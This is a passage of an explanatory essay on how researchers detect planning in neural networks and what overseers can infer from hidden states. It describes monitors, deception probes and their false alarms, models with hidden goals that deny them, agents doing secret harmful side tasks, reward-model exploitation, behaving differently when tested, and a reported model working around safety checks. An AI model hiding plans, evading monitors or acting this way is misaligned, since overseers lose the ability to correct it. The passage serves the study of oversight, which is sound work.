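The weights between channels show how the network builds a route. Some weights extend a path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the path meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can form. When two routes for a box conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

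The network also represents immediate and later moves in separate channels. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other, a long-term channel for the second push is active well before the first push. A short-term channel takes over after the first push.

Finding a readable plan in a network is easier than finding out how the plan works. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network but withheld Bush and colleagues' results. The agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results, had more trouble with the interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

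### Planning or familiar patterns

An experienced chess player may see a knight sacrifice on g6 and remember that a rook often mates on h4 afterwards, without calculating the moves. Leela could have learned many such patterns. Its state would then contain the third move because that move is part of the pattern, just as "York" follows "New".

This explanation accounts for the probe's 92% accuracy. It can also account for much of the patching results, because a network that recognises the pattern still has to check whether h4 is available to the rook. It fits Cruz's finding that the head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square, especially if checkmate follows. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports many features for familiar tactics in a newer Leela network, such as one for squares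 from which the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate.

Other chess results are harder to explain as stored patterns. In the altered boards, a one-piece change makes Leela drop the winning move but barely affects the smaller network, so any stored pattern would have to be very detailed. The piece-specific heads suggest that Leela computes a move's consequences from how the piece moves. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of target squares whether it involves moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. That looks more like a general way of relating moves than a memory of particular lines. Even so, Cruz says the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, which seems right for chess. Positions unlike any in the training games, or chess with slightly changed rules, would be a better test.

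Remembered routes explain much less in Sokoban. They don't explain why the route improves while the board stays the same, or why the network builds it square by square from both ends. They also don't explain why Taufeeque and colleagues could get a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level just by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. Each extension may be a small learned pattern, such as continuing right if the next square is free. But joining such steps into a route through a new level is a form of planning, so this version of the explanation isn't an alternative to planning.

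It is less clear that the Sokoban network compares the outcomes of different plans. Bush and colleagues include evaluation in their definition of planning, but their evidence for it is mainly examples in which the network abandons a poor route. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The 2025 study found competition between routes, but the one that connects to the target first tends to win.

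### What changes with text

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess has a complete list of legal moves and strong programs to judge them, which language lacks. Jenner and colleagues could take the third move from the puzzle and choose cases in which it was both forced and hard to see, but researchers studying couplets have no agreed closing word to look for.

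A plan that the model doesn't carry out is also harder to interpret when there is no agreed answer. Because Sandmann and colleagues knew which move was right, they could say that Leela had found it and then lost it. If a middle layer of a language model favours "light" but the model writes "night", the model may have dropped a plan, compared two options, or merely activated a related word.

Researchers also know less about where to look for plans in a language model. A chess network has a hidden state for the square h4 before the rook gets there, but a language model has no position for the eighth word of a line until it has written the first seven, so it has to store any plan for that word at earlier positions.

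The prediction distances for Sokoban and text aren't comparable either, because a Sokoban level leaves far fewer good ways to continue than a passage of text does. Probes predicted Sokoban moves 50 steps ahead, while Ma and Rui's probes on ordinary text did no better than word frequencies by eight tokens ahead.

The two-route experiment would still be useful to try with text. Hanna and Ameisen swapped the state at only one position in their story prompts, while Bush and colleagues changed the state at every square of the short route at every step. A closer equivalent would be to give a language model a graph with two correct routes and try to steer it from one to the other.

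## What an overseer can infer about unstated plans

An overseer, who may be a person or another program, has to judge whatever a model does next, while researchers can choose a couplet or a chess puzzle that suits their experiment. Many of the models being overseen are agents that run commands, edit files and use other software over many steps.

According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the best current monitors read text, checking an agent's actions and, where possible, the reasoning it writes before acting. If a model settled on a harmful plan without writing it down, such a monitor would have less to find. The paper adds that developers have repeatedly put pressure on models' written reasoning by accident during training, and that models can do more and more without it.

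### Likely, settled or arranged

Suppose an agent is told to repair a program and will end up deleting the program's error log. Early on, it asks for permission to change files in the folder that contains the log. An overseer who examines the agent's hidden state at that moment could make three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent will probably delete the log | Forecasts of this kind turn out right in new cases |
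| The agent has settled on deleting it | Changing only the representation of the deletion changes whether it happens, and the choice survives changes to the text in between |
| The agent is asking for permission in order to delete it | Changing that representation also changes the request, to suit the new goal |

The second and third claims roughly match the forward and backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen require. "Settled" also implies some persistence, since people tend to stick to their intentions. If the agent would abandon the deletion at the first doubt in its own reasoning, it had a tendency to delete the log but hadn't settled on doing so.

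A good forecast is enough reason for an overseer to pause the agent and look at what it is doing. But a report that the model was scheming needs evidence for all three claims.

### Forecasts before the first word

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested how well linear probes can predict a model's eventual answer from its hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They asked Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions and had it write an explanation before each answer. In one example, about bone cells called osteoclasts, the first words of the explanation would have suited either option.

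The probes beat chance on all eight sets of questions, but their accuracy varied a great deal. Ashok and May therefore let them abstain. Using prompts set aside for the purpose, they looked for the lowest confidence q at which

(correct predictions with confidence of at least q) / (all predictions with confidence of at least q) ≥ 0.9

In an invented example, a probe has a confidence of at least 0.8 on 400 of 1,000 prompts and is correct on 364 of those, or 91%. With q set to 0.8, it would make a forecast for about 40% of new prompts. For the rest, the model would continue writing without a forecast.

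The method comes from conformal prediction, which attaches error bounds to a classifier's output. The basic theorem guarantees that a classifier's set of possible labels contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, averaged over all cases. It requires new cases to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. Ashok and May's rule selects only the cases where the probe is confident, and it uses the same prompts to choose q and to check the accuracy, so the theorem doesn't directly guarantee 90% accuracy on new confident forecasts. In one test, accuracy on confident forecasts fell to 84%.

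The probes could forecast several kinds of behaviour:

- **Refusals.** On two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones, the probes made confident forecasts for over 15% and 44% of prompts. On a set that included malicious requests, they did so for 83%. Over 90% of these forecasts were right.
- **Formatting errors.** When the model had to answer in a structured data format, the probes forecast whether it would succeed for more than 8% of prompts in two datasets and abstained completely in a third.
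- **Low confidence.** The probes typically made a forecast for only about 4% of prompts when they had to predict whether the model would be confident in its answer.

Ashok and May found that probes failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They explain that this depends on knowledge the model lacks. For the same reason, a probe is unlikely to warn of harm that the model has no information about, such as a command damaging a file the model has never seen.

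The forecasts don't support the second claim. In the test with malicious requests, the prompt told the model to refuse them. A classifier that recognised a malicious request from its text could probably have forecast most of the refusals too, just as a reader of the prompt could guess many of the paragraph topics that ParaScopes decoded. This hardly matters for Ashok and May's main purpose, which was to save computation by stopping the model early when the probe was confident. Doing so cut computation by an average of 65% across 27 datasets and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

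### Answers that precede the written reasoning

If a model's answer is already fixed before it starts to write out its reasoning, the overseer is reading a justification of that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such cases in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

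The researchers recorded a model's hidden states just before it began reasoning, averaged them separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The resulting direction predicted answers to new questions with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The exception was logical deduction, with scores of 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on that task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. When a model needs written steps to find an answer, it seems to form the answer as it writes them.

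Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning. They also tested the models with a mistake added to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers, although the probes for that task had been nearly perfect. A hidden state can therefore predict an answer very well even if the model would abandon that answer after reading a bad argument.

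Steering along the same direction flipped many answers, more than steering in random directions did. The written reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. One model's reasoning, for example, included the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, the stated facts stayed true but the new answer didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. They found that the direction promotes general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The direction may therefore represent a judgement about the sentence the model has read, much as a rat's brain activity may represent which arm of a maze holds the food.

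In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 in both models and on both sets of questions. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the score dropped, but it was nearly perfect by the end. The first and last predictions matched more than 80% of the time.

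At the highest strengths, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the change. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked to hear a children's song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

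Two things weaken the conclusion that the models decide first and reason afterwards. The prompt shows which tools are available, so a reader could often tell whether one suits the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the model reasoned. On one set of questions, the strongest steering towards tool use flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning and 29% without it. If the reasoning only justified a settled decision, leaving it out should have made little difference. Steering may work partly through the written reasoning, although a longer response also has more tokens to steer.

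A clearer test would change the hidden state only at the end of the prompt and then let the model reason without further intervention. If the new decision appeared in most samples, regardless of how the reasoning went, the hidden state would have determined it before the reasoning began.

### A step written to reach a given answer

One well-known example supports the third claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that found the "rabbit" features, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. They told the model that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

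The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to make the answer 4. In the feature circuit, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted "8". Suppressing any of these features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the suggestion.

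Here the model does arrange an earlier step to reach a later result. But that result came from the prompt, so the overseer could already see the goal. The written reasoning concealed only how the model got 0.8. An overseer could have detected this without looking inside the model, by changing the suggested answer and checking whether the supposed calculation changed with it.

Finding such a case in ordinary use would be harder. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also couldn't explain why the model used the suggested answer.

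### Asking a model what it meant to write

An overseer could also ask the model what it intends, but a 2025 Anthropic experiment shows why the answer may be unreliable. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but they wrote the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

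The researchers then computed a direction for the concept of bread by taking the hidden state for a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. They added this direction to the model's activity at tokens before the reply. The model accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the direction after the reply had no similar effect.

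So the model's answer depended partly on a record of its earlier activity, but that activity hadn't produced the word, because the researchers had typed it. The planted concept made "bread" a likely reply, and the model may have checked only how likely the word was when asked whether it had intended it. In that case, its answer supports only the first of the three claims.

Models also have trouble identifying what is in their own activity. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated a related experiment in large open models. They planted a concept and asked whether the model noticed anything. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often guessed common, concrete things such as an apple. An overseer should therefore be cautious about a model's description of a plan, even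 if the model can detect that something is there.

### Alarms set off by the prompt

A detector for hidden plans may respond to deception or harm in the text the model has read, regardless of what the model is going to do. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured this kind of error in two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts that led the model to produce false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to deceive anyone. In one, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene and had to recite a student's excuse that his grandmother had needed surgery.

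Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the honest examples involving recital, sarcasm or a game of giving only wrong answers. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe raised false alarms on 96% of examples and the other on 4%. Both stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. A lie in the prompt therefore did not always set off the probes, which responded more reliably when the model itself played a part or wrote something false. Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes and models may behave differently.

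Matched prompts can show whether a deception detector tracks the prompt's topic or the model's behaviour. The experimenter needs some prompts that lead to a lie and others that lead to an honest answer, both among prompts that mention deception to the same extent and among prompts that don't mention it. A detector that tracks the topic will respond to every prompt that mentions deception, even when the model answers honestly, while one that tracks behaviour will respond before every lie, even when the prompt doesn't mention deception.

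An experimenter can't test a forecast by sampling many responses to a single prompt, because the responses all share the same hidden state at the end of the prompt. The test needs slightly different prompts that reliably lead to different behaviour. Without such prompts, the detector has to read the state after the model has started to write.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes after the model had responded. They found questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. Then they added a hint pointing to another answer and sampled up to 16 responses, to get some that followed the hint and some that didn't. In the larger models, their most complex probe distinguished the two kinds of response almost perfectly. Both kinds came from the same prompt, so the prompt couldn't explain the difference.

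They also tested eight versions of one model that pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Other researchers had trained seven of them. Two versions could give the same denial, true for one and false for the other, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told the two apart. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. But the versions have different weights, so their hidden states could differ for reasons unrelated to lying.

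Another version of the model avoids this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, while treating free customers normally. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free customers. If so, an overseer who tested only the free plan would have found nothing wrong, although the goal was still in the weights.

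Reading hidden states also added less than these figures suggest. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie, worked about as well. Across the eight versions of the model, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this simple method and 0.908 for the probe.

### Detecting an act or the plan for it

In a test closer to real oversight, Hollinsworth and colleagues told agents to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful side task. After each tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how the probe's output differed between the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

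The researchers labeled the steps before the agent began its side task as benign, even though its instructions already described that task. This is a good control for the content of the prompt, because a probe that merely responded to those instructions would have raised false alarms throughout the run.

It also means the probes were trained and tested to detect something that had already happened. In the early steps, the agent knew about the side task and may well have been preparing for it, but a probe could get a perfect score only by not flagging those steps. Such a probe can help an overseer stop sabotage that is under way, but it gives little information about a plan the agent hasn't begun to carry out.

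Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's output during training. One feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format.

That feature and several related ones did influence some responses. The model tended to add a verse about its own poem, because the reward models supposedly liked such verses. Suppressing the features lowered the probability of one such addition from about 48% to 12%. But an alarm based on the first feature would go off in every conversation, even when the model did nothing unusual. The feature reveals a lasting disposition, but an overseer would need other evidence to tell which responses that disposition was affecting.

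### When hidden plans are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 output in 1,000 follows a hidden plan, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 2% of the others. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 outputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden plan | 95 | 5 | 100 |
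| No hidden plan | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are true is

95 / 2,093 ≈ 4.5%

Catching every hidden plan would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 4.8%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. When hidden plans are rare, an overseer therefore gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few plans.

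The prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested suggest that many false alarms could come from jokes, games and role-play. If these made up 2% of ordinary outputs and the detector flagged 90% of them, they alone would produce a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. A test set without such outputs would make the detector look far better than it was.

A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer task. If it does so on 1% of an agent's steps, and the errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

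The alarms would still be useful. In the example, an output that sets off an alarm is about 45 times as likely as the average output to follow a hidden plan, which is a good reason to look more closely. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 69% of the outputs that set off both detectors would follow a hidden plan. But two probes that both react to role-play would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different method, such as changing the prompt or intervening on the hidden state.

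### Training models not to prepare

Instead of detecting plans, developers could try to prevent them with myopic training, which Wu and colleagues suggested might make models safer.

The idea has a serious weakness, because a plan can also help with the next token, as "accountant" helps a model choose "an". Similarly, an agent about to ask for permission to change a folder may predict its request better if it already represents what the permission is for. Myopic training would reward both representations, and later computation could then use them to complete the plans.

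Reinforcement learning creates another problem. In a simple version of it, the loss for each token is

−R log p

where p is the probability the model gave to that token and R measures how much better the whole response turned out than expected. Blocking the gradient between positions doesn't remove R. If asking for permission early in a task tends to lead to a high reward at the end, training will make the request more likely, even if no gradient passes from later tokens to the earlier hidden state.

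Myopic training also makes predictions worse, and the loss in accuracy tended to grow with model size. Developers who used it would give up performance, yet the model could still plan with features that are useful for the next token. It could also write its plans into its own text for later use.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, one of them myopically, and give both the tasks that Hanna and Ameisen used. If features for "accountant" still led the myopic copy to write "an", myopic training would not have removed even this short-range planning. Until a test shows that myopic training does remove such planning, it is more promising as a way to study why models store information than as a safeguard against scheming.

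### What developers report about current models

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. This is evidence about what the model represented while it acted, but it doesn't show that the model had planned the actions earlier.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that monitoring of the company's own use found no long-horizon strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety checks or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. If hidden plans occurred in 1 output in 10,000, only about 1 in 200 alarms from the detector in the invented example would be correct.

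Failing to detect plans is also weaker evidence that there are none if a model is good at hiding them. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

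Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the system card for Mythos 5.2 measures this using the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

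A score of 6 implies that the model's awareness of being tested helped cause its choice, which is a stronger claim than that the model was aware. The most direct evidence would come from suppressing that awareness and seeing whether the choice changed. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

That estimate would affect how far an overseer can rely on any probe tuned on test conversations. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, an error rate measured on those conversations may not hold in ordinary use.
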